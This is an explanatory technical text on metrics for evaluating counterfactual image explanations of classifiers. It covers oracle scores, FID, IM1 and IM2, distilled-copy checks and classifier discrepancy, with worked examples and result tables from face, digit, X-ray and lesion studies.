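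On the smiling task, Bender and colleagues' four explainers score between 70.7% and 78.9%, too close together to exclude any of them. The scores differ more on a synthetic dataset of grey squares, but the highest scores there can be misleading because they cover only the squares whose prediction flipped. ACE, an explainer that filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, scores 99.5% but flips the prediction for only 3.4% of the squares. A version of Bender and colleagues' own explainer without its smoothing step scores 100% with a flip rate of 2%.

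Attribute scores and perceptual distance can also rank methods differently. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reports correlation difference, which it describes as the average number of other attributes that change unintentionally. On the smiling task, DiME's perceptual distance (LPIPS) was almost five times ACE's, 0.169 against 0.035, but its correlation difference was slightly lower, 2.52 against 2.76. On the age task, DiME's correlation difference was lower by a wider margin, 4.00 against 5.73. An evaluator would therefore choose ACE to limit visible differences but DiME to limit the number of named attributes that change.

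All these scores depend on the list of attributes. If a watermark becomes darker and "watermark" isn't on the list, the scores can miss the one change that mattered.

### Restricting the edit to a region

An alternative to measuring how far a change spreads is to restrict the explainer to a chosen region of the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem this addresses. An earlier explainer turned a photograph of a jay into a "bulbul", another kind of bird, by changing its head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the result which of these changes had mattered.

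Their method, RCSB, changes only the pixels inside a chosen region. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of images, redraws the region while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the target class. The region can come from a heatmap, a program that outlines a named object, or a user who paints it. To use a heatmap, they divide the image into small squares, add up the heatmap values in each, and select the squares with the highest totals until these cover a set share of the image.

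Changing only one region of an image rules out anything outside that region as the cause of the classifier's new output. In one photograph of a cat, changing only the paws made the classifier output "tiger", and so did changing only the snout.

Sobieski and colleagues measure sparsity with COUT (counterfactual transition), which copies the changed pixels into the query image step by step, starting with the largest changes. At each step the classifier gives the probabilities of the source and target classes. COUT is the average target probability minus the average source probability, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is high when changing the first few pixels flips the prediction. For changes between zebras and sorrel horses, earlier explainers scored between −0.45 and −0.06, and their method, RCSB, scored between 0.70 and 0.74. But three other inpainting methods, given regions chosen in the same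 way and the same kind of guidance, scored between 0.45 and 0.77. The improvement therefore seems to come more from restricting the changes to a region and guiding them than from the particular inpainting model. COUT uses only the output of the classifier being explained, so a small adversarial patch could score well.

Restricting the edit requires someone to choose a suitable region beforehand. A heatmap may highlight the wrong place, and users may pick the region they already suspect. Some changes, such as a shift in lighting, are not confined to one region, and others, such as a smile and lipstick, occur in the same region. The inpainting model also has limits, since it was trained on masks covering 20% to 30% of an image. Sobieski and colleagues left out images whose object outlines covered more than 40%.

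A flip also does not prove that the classifier normally relies on the chosen region. Sobieski and colleagues paired photographs at random with irregular masks. When the masks covered only 10% to 20% of the image, RCSB still flipped 87.6% to 96.9% of predictions, depending on the classes. If changing almost any region can flip the prediction, changing the cat's paws may be enough to produce "tiger" even if paws are not important in most photographs of tigers.

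### What the scores can rule out

The clearest reason to reject an explainer on these scores is that its changes are too small to see. If no pixel value changes by more than the smallest step an image file can record, a person can't see any difference. The largest pixel change is a safer test of this than the average, because a new mole on a cheek is easy to see but barely affects an average over the whole face.

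Perceptual distance can show that a counterfactual changes too much. If the counterfactual image is as far from its query image as a photograph of someone else would be, the explainer has probably replaced the person, and comparing the two images no longer isolates a reason for the classifier's decision. An attribute sparsity near 0 is also a warning, because no single named feature stands out. High concentration is weaker evidence, because a change to blond hair and a change to one stray pixel can both produce it.

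Good scores on all of these measures would show that the change is visible, local and mostly confined to one attribute on a list, but not that anyone understands it, because none of the calculations involves a viewer. When ACE made faces look older, it gave some women dark patches on the chin. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* attributes the patches to the men in the training data, among whom having a beard correlates with age. A viewer could easily point to such a patch but mistake it for a shadow.

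## Checking the target class without new human labels

Every photograph in CelebA comes with labels, but when an explainer changes a face so that the classifier outputs "smiling", the resulting counterfactual image has no label for whether the face smiles. The classifier's output is no evidence that it does, because the explainer searched for an image that would produce that output, and an adversarial change can produce it without adding a smile. People could label the images, but this takes a long time in large evaluations. Väth and colleagues generated 92,400 images to study seven classifiers, and at ten seconds an image, one person would need more than 250 hours to label them.

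Evaluators train separate networks on labelled photographs and apply them to the synthesised images. This avoids the need for people to label the synthesised images, but it assumes that the networks classify these images roughly as a person would.

### The oracle score

Hvilshøj and colleagues train one additional classifier, which they call the oracle, and count how often it agrees with the explained classifier:

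$$\text{oracle score}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[f(c)=o(c)]$$

C is the set of counterfactual images, f the explained classifier and o the oracle. The bracket contributes 1 when their outputs match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is that an adversarial change exploits accidents of one network's weights, so it should have little effect on a network with different weights, while a raised mouth should affect both. (Rodríguez and colleagues used their oracle the opposite way and counted disagreement as success, because they wanted changes other than the smile.)

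Suppose an explainer edits 100 unsmiling faces to change the classifier's prediction to "smiling". The classifier outputs "smiling" for 90 of the edited images, and the oracle agrees on 60 of those. The classifier still outputs "not smiling" for the other 10, and the oracle agrees on 9 of those. The oracle score over all 100 images is 69%. Hvilshøj and colleagues leave out images whose prediction did not change, which gives 60 out of 90, or 67%.

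Leaving those images out matters because two good classifiers agree on most real photographs, so an explainer that returned every query image unchanged would score close to 100% on the full set. Väth and colleagues call the oracle score "not fit for purpose" because it counts agreement on any class. They replace it with oracle target accuracy, the share of images that the oracle assigns to the target class, which is 61% in the example. This measure also has a weakness, since it includes the one image that the oracle assigned to the target class but the explained classifier did not. In Väth and colleagues' test with an untrained network, no prediction flipped to the target class, yet the trained classifiers still assigned between 14% and 23% of the images to that class.

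Another of their experiments shows why it is useful to check the images with a second network. When they removed a robust classifier's guidance from their explainer, the flip rate for AlexNet, an older image classifier, fell only from 99% to 98%. But the share of AlexNet's counterfactual images that four other trained classifiers assigned to the target class fell from 32–43% to 3–10%. One of the four was the robust classifier itself, but the other three showed the same drop.

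A low score may be due to the classifier rather than the explainer. Väth and colleagues argue that most of their classifiers rely on features that do not really define the class, so changing those features in an image can flip the classifier's prediction without changing the oracles' predictions. The image may then be representative of the class as the classifier has learned it, and the low score is a reason to distrust the classifier.

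A high score can also mislead, because adversarial changes sometimes change the output of more than one network, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Using several oracles makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Väth and colleagues use a committee of classifiers with different designs. Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, average the score over ten oracles that start from different random weights. Neither precaution helps much if all the oracles learned the same mistake from the same training images.

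### Effects on other labels

CelebA's 40 attribute labels allow a more detailed check. Hvilshøj and colleagues train a separate oracle for each attribute of interest and measure how much its output differs between the query image and the counterfactual image. They call the result the label variation score:

$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\big[\,o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\,\big]$$

Here l is the attribute, o_l its oracle, and x' the counterfactual image made from x. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, d_JS, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each set from the average of the two. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

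Suppose the smile oracle gives the query image a 10% probability of smiling and the counterfactual image 90%. The average is 50%, and each prediction's divergence from it is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.37. If the lipstick oracle's probability rises only from 20% to 30%, the divergence is about 0.007. The explainer has therefore changed the smile a great deal and the lipstick hardly at all.

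Someone still has to decide which attributes may change. In an example from Hvilshøj and colleagues, adding makeup to a face should also raise the lipstick score, because lipstick is a kind of makeup, but should leave the smile unchanged. Their generative explainer roughly met this expectation on photographs of faces. It strongly affected the oracles for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and had little effect on those for smiling and high cheekbones.

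However, the divergence ignores the direction of a change. A fall from 90% to 10% scores the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, so an explainer that removed smiles would score the same as one that correctly added them. The measure also needs a dataset with several labels per image, and it cannot detect a darker watermark if none of the labels cover watermarks.

### Class-specific autoencoders

IM1 and IM2, the measures that Van Looveren and Klaise introduced in 2019, replace the oracle with autoencoders. An autoencoder trained only on 9s learns to compress and rebuild 9s, and usually makes larger errors on other digits. IM1 compares how well two such networks rebuild the counterfactual image c:

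$$\text{IM1}=\frac{E_{\text{target}}}{E_{\text{source}}+\varepsilon}$$

IM1 is E_target / (E_source + ε). E_target is the sum of squared pixel differences between the counterfactual image c and the version rebuilt by the autoencoder for the target class. E_source is the same sum for the source-class autoencoder, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If an explainer turns a 7 into a 9, and the autoencoder for 9s rebuilds the result with a squared error of 12 while the autoencoder for 7s has an error of 20, IM1 is 0.6. A value below 1 means that the image fits the target class better than the source class.

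IM1 can separate explainers quite well on digits. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues tested two ways of moving an image towards the target digit. One uses gradients and tends to move the image most of the way, while the other stops at the smallest shift that flips the prediction. The gradient versions averaged 0.65. The versions that stop early averaged 1.11 and 1.24, so by this measure their images still fitted the source class better on average, even though the classifier's prediction had changed.

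The ratio also depends on how easy each class is to rebuild. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a handwritten 1 that an explainer changed into a 7 in one case and a 0 in another. The two results looked about equally realistic to them, but the 7 scored twice as well. They suggest that images with more white pixels produce larger errors.

IM2 compares two rebuilt versions of c, R_target from the target-class autoencoder and R_all from an autoencoder trained on all classes:

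$$\text{IM2}=\frac{\lVert R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{all}}\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert_1+\varepsilon}$$

If the two rebuilt images differ by a squared distance of 2 and the absolute pixel values of c add up to 400, IM2 is 0.005. A low value should mean that the image fits both the target class and the data as a whole. But an almost black image contains little that the two networks could rebuild differently. In one of Hvilshøj and colleagues' examples, such an image scored better than a recognisable 8, and they found that darkening images generally improves the score. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues left IM2 out of their main table because Schut and colleagues had found that it fails to distinguish images that resemble the training data from those that do not.

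### Fréchet Inception Distance

To compute FID, the most common measure of realism, an evaluator first uses a network, usually one called Inception V3, to turn each image into a list of features. The next step is to calculate the average features of the real and the synthesised images, μ₁ and μ₂, and the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which describe how the features vary together:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)-2\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right)$$

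With only one feature, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs of smiles, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 in the counterfactual images, FID is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

FID only compares collections of images, so reassigning the counterfactuals to different query images would not change it, even though every explanation would then show the wrong person.

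The meaning of an FID score also depends on which real images are used for comparison. Ntrougkas and colleagues compare the counterfactual images with the query images, so an explainer that changes nothing gets a perfect score of 0. They point out that neither extreme is good, because an FID of 0 means no edit and a very high FID means a ruined image. They therefore vary the strength of each explainer's edits and plot FID against COUT, which measures how quickly the largest changes flip the prediction. At equal FID, they prefer the explainer with the higher COUT.

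Sevellec and colleagues compute FID twice, against real images of the target class and of the source class. The distance to the target class comes closest to measuring whether the changes are representative of the class in the world. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, their explainer scored 62.5 against the target class, and the older C3LT scored 115.0. They warn that single-class distances are higher than ordinary FID because they use fewer images, so the scores are useful only for comparing explainers within the same test.

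Väth and colleagues are less careful about this. They define FID as a comparison with the original photographs, which belong to the source class, but interpret a low value as closeness to the target class. An explainer that turned cheetahs into leopards could get a worse FID under their definition than one that left the cheetahs unchanged.

An explainer can have a good FID even when few of its images reach the target class. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues on handwritten digits, two older explainers, REVISE and CEM, had the best FIDs of all the methods, 1.96 and 2.71, but only 2% and 3% of their images reached the target class. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the changes were adversarial, but with so few successes, it seems at least as likely that most of the digits had barely changed.

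Several researchers have modified FID because of such problems. Oueslati and colleagues compute it over a window that slides across the image, since ordinary FID often misses flaws when the two images are nearly the same. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) introduces R-FID, which takes its features from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. An explainer that improves ordinary FID by exploiting adversarial directions should gain less on R-FID. Neither modification pairs each counterfactual with its query image.

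### Three explainers on digits and faces

Hvilshøj and colleagues applied most of these measures to the same three explainers. The gradient explainer searches directly over the pixels, as Wachter and colleagues proposed. The prototype explainer, by Van Looveren and Klaise, also pulls the image towards typical examples of the target class. The generative explainer uses an invertible network, which classifies images when run forwards and generates them when run backwards. The datasets were MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photographs. In the photographs, the explainers added or removed makeup.

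| Dataset and explainer | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 × 100 (lower is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Oracle score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73.4% |
| MNIST, prototype | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 37.7% |
| MNIST, generative | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93.1% |
| CelebA-HQ, gradient | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| CelebA-HQ, prototype | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
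| CelebA-HQ, generative | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

In their judgement, the generative explainer made the most readable images on both datasets, while the other two mostly made small, adversarial-like changes. The IM1 and IM2 scores match this judgement on digits but not on faces, where the generative explainer scores worst on both measures, by small margins. A likely reason is that faces with and without makeup are otherwise almost the same. An autoencoder trained on either group can rebuild both about equally well, so the ratio stays near 1 whatever the explainer does.

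The Fréchet distance has the opposite problem. It ranks the generative explainer first on faces, but on digits it gives a better score to the gradient explainer, whose results are harder to recognise as the target digit. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that the network may filter out tiny changes before they reach the features, or that such changes may not affect the averages. Because their images were much smaller than those Inception V3 takes, they used features from a network with the same design as the classifier that the gradient and prototype explainers explained. The result may therefore not carry over exactly to ordinary FID.

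Only the oracle score ranks the generative explainer first on both datasets. On faces, however, the gradient explainer scores 82.8%, within about seven points of the generative explainer. Every image in this comparison had already flipped the explained classifier. If the oracle had not responded to the gradient explainer's small changes, it would mostly have kept the original label and the score would have been low, as it is for the prototype explainer. The changes must therefore have affected the oracle too. Either they contain some real makeup or they are adversarial changes that work on both networks, and the score cannot distinguish these possibilities.

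The comparison has another weakness, which Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the gradient and prototype explainers on an ordinary convolutional network, but tested the generative explainer on the invertible network that it also uses to make images. Its better scores may therefore come partly from the classifier. This matters less for studying how the measures behave, which was their purpose, than it would for choosing an explainer. They also judged the measures against their own impression of the images, since they ran no study with other viewers.

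### Rescaling the same images

Image files store brightness as whole numbers, which researchers rescale before giving them to a network, some to a range of 0 to 1 and others to −0.5 to 0.5. The choice doesn't change what a person sees, but Hvilshøj and colleagues found that it can change the scores considerably. They converted the same counterfactual digits to each range and trained new scoring networks for each.

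| Explainer | Oracle score, −0.5 to 0.5 | Oracle score, 0 to 1 | IM2 × 100, −0.5 to 0.5 | IM2 × 100, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.4% | 48.3% | 0.55 | 2.46 |
| Prototype | 37.7% | 38.5% | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Generative | 93.1% | 91.9% | 0.17 | 1.47 |

The gradient explainer's oracle score fell by 25 points although its images were the same. Each of its scores had a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way, but that interval accounts only for the choice of test images, not of oracle. The generative explainer's score barely changed. A plausible explanation is that almost any network trained on digits will classify a clearly drawn 9 as a 9, while a faint adversarial pattern works on only some networks. If so, a score that varies widely between oracles is a warning sign, and evaluators should report the spread as well as the average.

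Much of the change in IM2 comes from its denominator, the sum of the absolute pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, most of them black. On the 0 to 1 scale, a black pixel is 0 and adds nothing to this sum. On the other scale it is −0.5 and adds 0.5, so an entirely black image has a sum of 392. Dividing by the larger sum makes the score look better.

The best explainer on each measure was the same under both scales, so it is fairly safe to compare scores within one paper but not between papers. Someone who compared the prototype explainer's IM2 of 0.53 from a paper using one scale with the generative explainer's 1.47 from a paper using the other would pick the wrong explainer. Hvilshøj and colleagues point to two published papers that used different scales and reported IM2 scores differing by about a factor of ten. They propose that everyone use the same scoring networks with a fixed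 range.

### Agreement with a distilled copy

Bender and colleagues check for adversarial changes with a copy of the explained classifier. They train a new network, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the original's outputs, a procedure called distillation. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactual images that also flip the copy:

$$\text{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flip both}}}{N_{\text{flip original}}}$$

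The results can differ sharply from the flip rate. For an ordinary smile classifier, the explainer DiME flipped every prediction, and 91% of its images also flipped the copy's prediction. Bender and colleagues then trained a new classifier on photographs to which they had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling. DiME still flipped 88.5% of this classifier's predictions, but only 12.4% of those images also flipped the copy's prediction, so about 11 in 100 attempts flipped both.

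Like Bender and colleagues' sparsity score, the rate leaves out failed attempts, so ACE scored 100% on the grey squares despite a flip rate of 3.4%. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the non-adversarial flip rate, which is the number of images that flip both networks divided by the number of query images. By this measure, ACE would score 3.4% on the squares.

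The copy learns to imitate the classifier, including its shortcuts. If a smile classifier responds to blond hair, a good copy does too, and a counterfactual that turns the hair blond passes the test whether or not the person is smiling. A high non-adversarial rate is therefore evidence that a change is representative of the class as the classifier has learned it, or at least that the change does not depend on one particular set of weights.

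The test may also favour SCE, the explainer that Bender and colleagues designed, because SCE searches for counterfactual images using a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier and the test then checks them on another distilled copy. SCE had the highest non-adversarial rate in most of their comparisons, including 100% on the photographs with the copyright tag, and this similarity may explain some of its advantage.

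Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some failures. An adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass both versions of the test. Replacing each query image with one standard example of the target class would also give a perfect non-adversarial flip rate. In their experiments with hair colour, SCE often flipped the prediction by adding masks and textures that no longer looked like a face, but this did not lower its score. They therefore also print the results for sixteen randomly drawn photographs, including the failures, so that readers can see problems the measures do not detect.

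Chowdhury and colleagues use a simpler test that needs no second network. They blur each counterfactual image slightly, which should destroy fine adversarial noise, and check whether the explained classifier still assigns it to the target class. When they tested PGD, a standard adversarial attack, its success rate fell from 100% to 74% on handwritten digits but stayed at 99% on microscope images of blood cells, although its changes there were also noise. So a large drop is a good reason to suspect adversarial noise, but a method that shows no drop may still be producing it.

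### When the oracle has learned the same shortcut

Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained their smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling face had blond hair or bangs. An oracle trained on those photographs could also reach high accuracy by relying on hair. If an explainer then turned an unsmiling woman's hair blond, both networks might output "smiling", and the change would count as a success under the oracle score. Training ten oracles would not help, because they could all learn the same rule. Agreement between networks trained on the same data shows, at best, that the change is representative of the class in that dataset.

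To avoid this, an evaluator can train the oracle on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. Bender, Kunz and colleagues test explainers on a classifier of blond hair. 98% of its training photographs showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond, so it learned to rely partly on the person's sex. Their oracle was trained on data in which blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women were equally represented. Sex did not help to predict hair colour in this data, so the oracle had to learn what blond hair looks like. It was more than 90% accurate in each of the four groups.

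The oracle also has separate outputs for blondness and maleness. If an explainer makes a dark-haired man's face more feminine and the classifier switches to "blond", the oracle's outputs can show that the sex changed and the hair did not. An oracle trained on the biased photographs might have agreed with the classifier, so disagreement with a balanced oracle is informative. The disagreement reveals the shortcut to someone who wants to find out what the classifier learned, and it counts against the explainer only if the purpose is to show what blond hair looks like.

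Bender and colleagues had done something similar in 2025 with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They trained their classifier on a selection in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They trained the oracle to predict both the tissue type and the hospital, using the full collection, which has no such pattern.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) change named attributes of an X-ray, such as the patient's sex or the presence of fluid around the lungs, and use oracles to check the result. In chest X-rays, disease correlates with the direction from which the image was taken, so an oracle could partly predict fluid from the direction. To remove this shortcut, they split the data by direction, train a fluid oracle for each one,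 and check each synthesised image with the oracle for the direction it appears to show.

An oracle can still be inaccurate after the shortcut is removed. Xing and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the oracle ranks a random image with fluid above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The fluid oracles reached 0.86 and 0.81 on X-rays from a large American collection, but only 0.66 for one direction in a smaller Brazilian collection. If an oracle makes that many mistakes on real X-rays, a low score for synthesised ones could easily be due to the oracle's errors.

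Balancing the data also requires someone to have noticed the shortcut and labelled it, for example by recording which photographs have a watermark. Even then, the explainer and the oracle can both depend on the same labels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues propose an explainer that edits faces along directions they fitted to CelebA's labels for hair colour and sex, and the oracle learned from the same labels. They acknowledge that this favours their explainer on some measures, and say they found no independent network reliable enough to replace the oracle.

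### What papers report

In 2023, Väth and colleagues recommended four measures as a minimum for diffusion-based explainers: the flip rate to the target class, oracle target accuracy from a committee of classifiers, LPIPS for closeness to the query image, and FID for realism. They also wanted to measure diversity, but generating several images for each photograph would have taken too long on their hardware.

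Papers from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on this set.

| Paper | Flip rate | Second network | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, 2025 | yes | distilled copy | no | no |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025 | yes | no, blurs the images instead | yes | yes |
| Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026 | only combined with the copy's | distilled copy | no | no |
| Sevellec and colleagues, 2026 | yes | no | no | yes, to target and source class |
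| Ntrougkas and colleagues, 2026 | yes | no | yes | yes, to the query images |

None of the five reports all four measures, and none checks the target class with a committee of independently trained classifiers. Oueslati and colleagues come closer to this by measuring the flip rate with an external classifier, but they use pixel distances to measure closeness.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues deliberately leave out FID because it scores a set of images rather than a single explanation. They leave out LPIPS and other distances because an edit that spreads many small changes over the image can score well and still be useless. Both objections are sound, but they apply only to using these measures alone. A very high FID or LPIPS can still reveal the masks and textures that their own flip rate missed.

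Leaving out the oracle is harder to defend, because the evaluation may then have no check from outside the explained classifier. On handwritten digits, Sevellec and colleagues report that 99.6% of their counterfactual images reach the target class, and that these images have the lowest FID to that class among the explainers they compare. The explained classifier judged whether the images reached the target class. It also supplied the features for FID, because Inception V3 is poorly suited to digits. Its outputs had already helped to train the explainer. The printed digits look convincing, but an adversarial change that moved the classifier's features far enough could have produced similar numbers.

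## Training a second classifier on the synthesised images

An oracle learns from real photographs and then classifies synthesised images, whose true labels are unknown. Thiagarajan and colleagues instead train a new classifier on the synthesised images and test it on real photographs, which people have already labelled. They propose the resulting score, which they call classifier discrepancy, as a test of whether an explainer's changes are representative of the target class.

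### The procedure

The test starts from a classifier with two classes, such as "not smiling" (class 0) and "smiling" (class 1), and an explainer for it.

1. Take a set of real class-0 photographs.
2. Use the explainer to turn each of them into a class-1 image.
3. Train a second classifier on the real class-0 photographs and the synthesised class-1 images. Its training set contains no real smiles.
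4. Test both classifiers on the same real, labelled photographs of both classes.
5. Subtract the second classifier's accuracy from the original's.

As a formula, with f for the original classifier and f₂ for the second one:

$$\text{classifier discrepancy}=\operatorname{acc}(f,X_{\text{test}})-\operatorname{acc}(f_2,X_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose the test set contains 500 smiling and 500 unsmiling faces. If the original classifier gets 920 right and the second gets 840 right, classifier discrepancy (lower is better) is 0.92 − 0.84 = 0.08. Training on synthesised smiles instead of real ones led to 80 fewer correct answers out of 1,000.

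This works because the training set contains both the synthesised image and its query image, with opposite labels. For example, the same woman appears twice, in the same light and in front of the same wall, labelled "not smiling" in one image and "smiling" in the other. The second classifier can't use what the two images share to separate the classes, so it has to rely on whatever the explainer changed. If the explainer raised the corners of the mouth, the second classifier learns to detect raised mouths, which also occur in real photographs of people smiling. If the explainer added a faint pattern of noise that real photographs lack, the second classifier learns to detect the noise and labels nearly every test photograph "not smiling". About half of those labels are correct, so the discrepancy is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. A discrepancy of 0.08 is much closer to 0 than to 0.42, which is good evidence,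 though not proof, that the synthesised images contain what distinguishes a smile.

People labelled the test photographs, so the score depends on what people call smiling, which may differ from what the original classifier learned. If the original classifier relied on hair colour, a faithful explainer might make the hair blond in every query image. The second classifier would then learn to detect blond hair and do badly on ordinary photographs, so the explainer would score poorly. A developer looking for such shortcuts should therefore not choose an explainer by this score alone.

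Nobody has to label the synthesised images, because each gets the target class as its label. But someone must still have identified the class-0 photographs and labelled the test set. CelebA already has these labels, whereas a hospital with a new kind of scan would have to pay experts for them.

### How DISC makes its images

Thiagarajan and colleagues used the test on their own explainer, DISC (Deep Inversion for Synthesizing Counterfactuals). Given a query image x, DISC looks for the image x' that minimises

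$$\lambda_1\sum_l d\big(\Psi_l(x'),\Psi_l(x)\big)+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{manifold}}(x')+\lambda_3\,L_{\text{target}}\big(f(x'),y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Ψ_l(x) denotes the features that layer l of the classifier computes from x, so the first term keeps x' close to the query image in the classifier's latent space rather than in pixel space. The second term keeps x' near the data manifold, and the third is small when the classifier outputs the target class. The three λs weight the terms.

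Many images have nearly the same internal features, and most of them look unnatural, so DISC also needs an image prior, which is a preference for natural-looking images. The comparison covers the same five versions as the pixel error and concentration scores. Between them, these versions use three priors, which are the smoothness penalty, the deep image prior and the implicit representation. With the last two, DISC searches over the weights of the network that generates the image instead of over pixels. The deep image prior works because the structure of its untrained network favours natural images over noise.

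The manifold term uses error prediction. An additional network, trained alongside the classifier, learns to rank images by the size of the classifier's error on them. A high predicted error suggests that an image is unlike those the classifier has learned to handle. During the search, DISC pushes the predicted error of x' towards a typical value, which Thiagarajan and colleagues set to the median for held-out real images. They also tried a manifold term that compares an image's features with the centre of each class, but on faces it produced much the same changes as using no manifold term.

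A weaker first term should allow larger changes, but weakening it all at once often produced unrealistic images. DISC therefore weakens it in stages, and at each stage lets one more layer of the drawing network change.

### Results for the five versions

Thiagarajan and colleagues used 5,000 unsmiling and 5,000 smiling faces. For skin lesions, they used 800 images of melanoma as class 0 and images of ordinary moles as class 1. Their classifiers were ResNet-18s, which are standard small image networks, and took 96×96-pixel images.

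| Version of DISC | Faces: classifier discrepancy | Lesions: classifier discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty (baseline) | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.13 |
| Deep image prior | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Implicit representation | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |
| Deep image prior + error prediction | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| Implicit representation + error prediction | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |

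The table gives only differences in accuracy, so we have to assume a starting value. If the original smile classifier was 92% accurate, the second classifier was 61% accurate when trained on the baseline's images and 84% accurate when trained on the full version's. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. On that assumption, the baseline's images provided about a quarter of the improvement over random guessing that real images provide, and the full version's images provided about four fifths.

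Error prediction made the largest difference. Adding it to the implicit representation lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.08 on faces and from 0.25 to 0.11 on lesions. Adding it to the deep image prior lowered the scores by less, 0.08 on faces and 0.11 on lesions. The choice between these two stronger priors is less clear. Without error prediction, the deep image prior scored better on faces and the implicit representation on lesions, but both differences are well within the spreads. With error prediction, the implicit representation scored better on both datasets, with ranges that only just touch. On lesions, the scores of the three versions without error prediction vary so much that their order means little.

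The two best versions also had an advantage over the others. Their error predictor was trained on labelled images alongside the classifier, so they could use additional information about the training data. This is a legitimate way to build an explainer, but it makes DISC more dependent on the training data than a method that needs only a finished classifier.

Thiagarajan and colleagues describe the deep image prior's changes as too small to see, yet it scored better than the baseline, whose changes were large and spread over the whole image. A second classifier can evidently learn something useful from changes that a person would miss, so a low classifier discrepancy is not evidence that a change is interpretable. The case for the full version is stronger because it also had the lowest concentration.

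For the lesions, the target class was the harmless mole, so the score of 0.11 suggests that DISC is fairly good at turning a melanoma into a typical mole. The score doesn't measure whether DISC can add the signs of melanoma to a mole, which would probably be more useful to someone who wants to learn what melanoma looks like.

All five rows are versions of one framework, so the comparison shows which parts of DISC matter, but not whether DISC does better than an outside explainer, such as one built on a generative model. Thiagarajan and colleagues designed DISC for cases where such a model isn't available, for example because the training data are private. They could still have included such an explainer for reference, since CelebA is public.

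### Substitutability

Before DISC, *ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of retraining a classifier on counterfactual images, under the name substitutability. Its explainer is a generative network trained for one particular classifier. Given a query image, the network produces a transformed image of the other class and a mask that marks the pixels to change. It can also produce a composite that takes the marked pixels from the transformed image and the rest from the query image.

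A counterfactual image is substitutable, in their definition, if it can replace a real image of the target class in the training set without affecting the classifier's performance. They measure this for a whole set of images. If the retrained classifier reaches R% of the original classifier's score on the test set, the images are R% substitutable:

$$R=100\times\frac{\operatorname{acc}(f_2,X_{\text{test}})}{\operatorname{acc}(f,X_{\text{test}})}$$

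In their example, the original classifier scores 90% and the retrained one 45%, so the images are 50% substitutable. With two equally common classes, this is worse than guessing, which would score 50% and make the images 56% substitutable. The accuracies of 0.92 and 0.84 from the smile example give 91% substitutability.

Their results table lists the accuracies themselves. The numbers below are for classifiers trained with transformed images in place of the real images of one of the two classes. The heart scans are ultrasound images that show either two or four chambers.

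| Task | One class replaced | Other class replaced | Real images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with or without glasses | 93.6% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Faces with or without a moustache | 76.7% | 75.2% | 83.9% |
| Faces with or without black hair | 75.7% | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Two-chamber or four-chamber heart scans | 95.5% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Coats or pullovers | 75.8% | 73.7% | 94.1% |
| Handwritten 3s or 8s | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

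Replacing real images with synthesised ones lowered the second classifier's performance by at most 2.9 percentage points for glasses, but by 18 to 20 for coats and pullovers. This is probably because ExplainGAN's training penalises changes that spread over many pixels. Glasses take up a small, well-defined part of a photograph, whereas turning a coat into a pullover can affect the whole garment.

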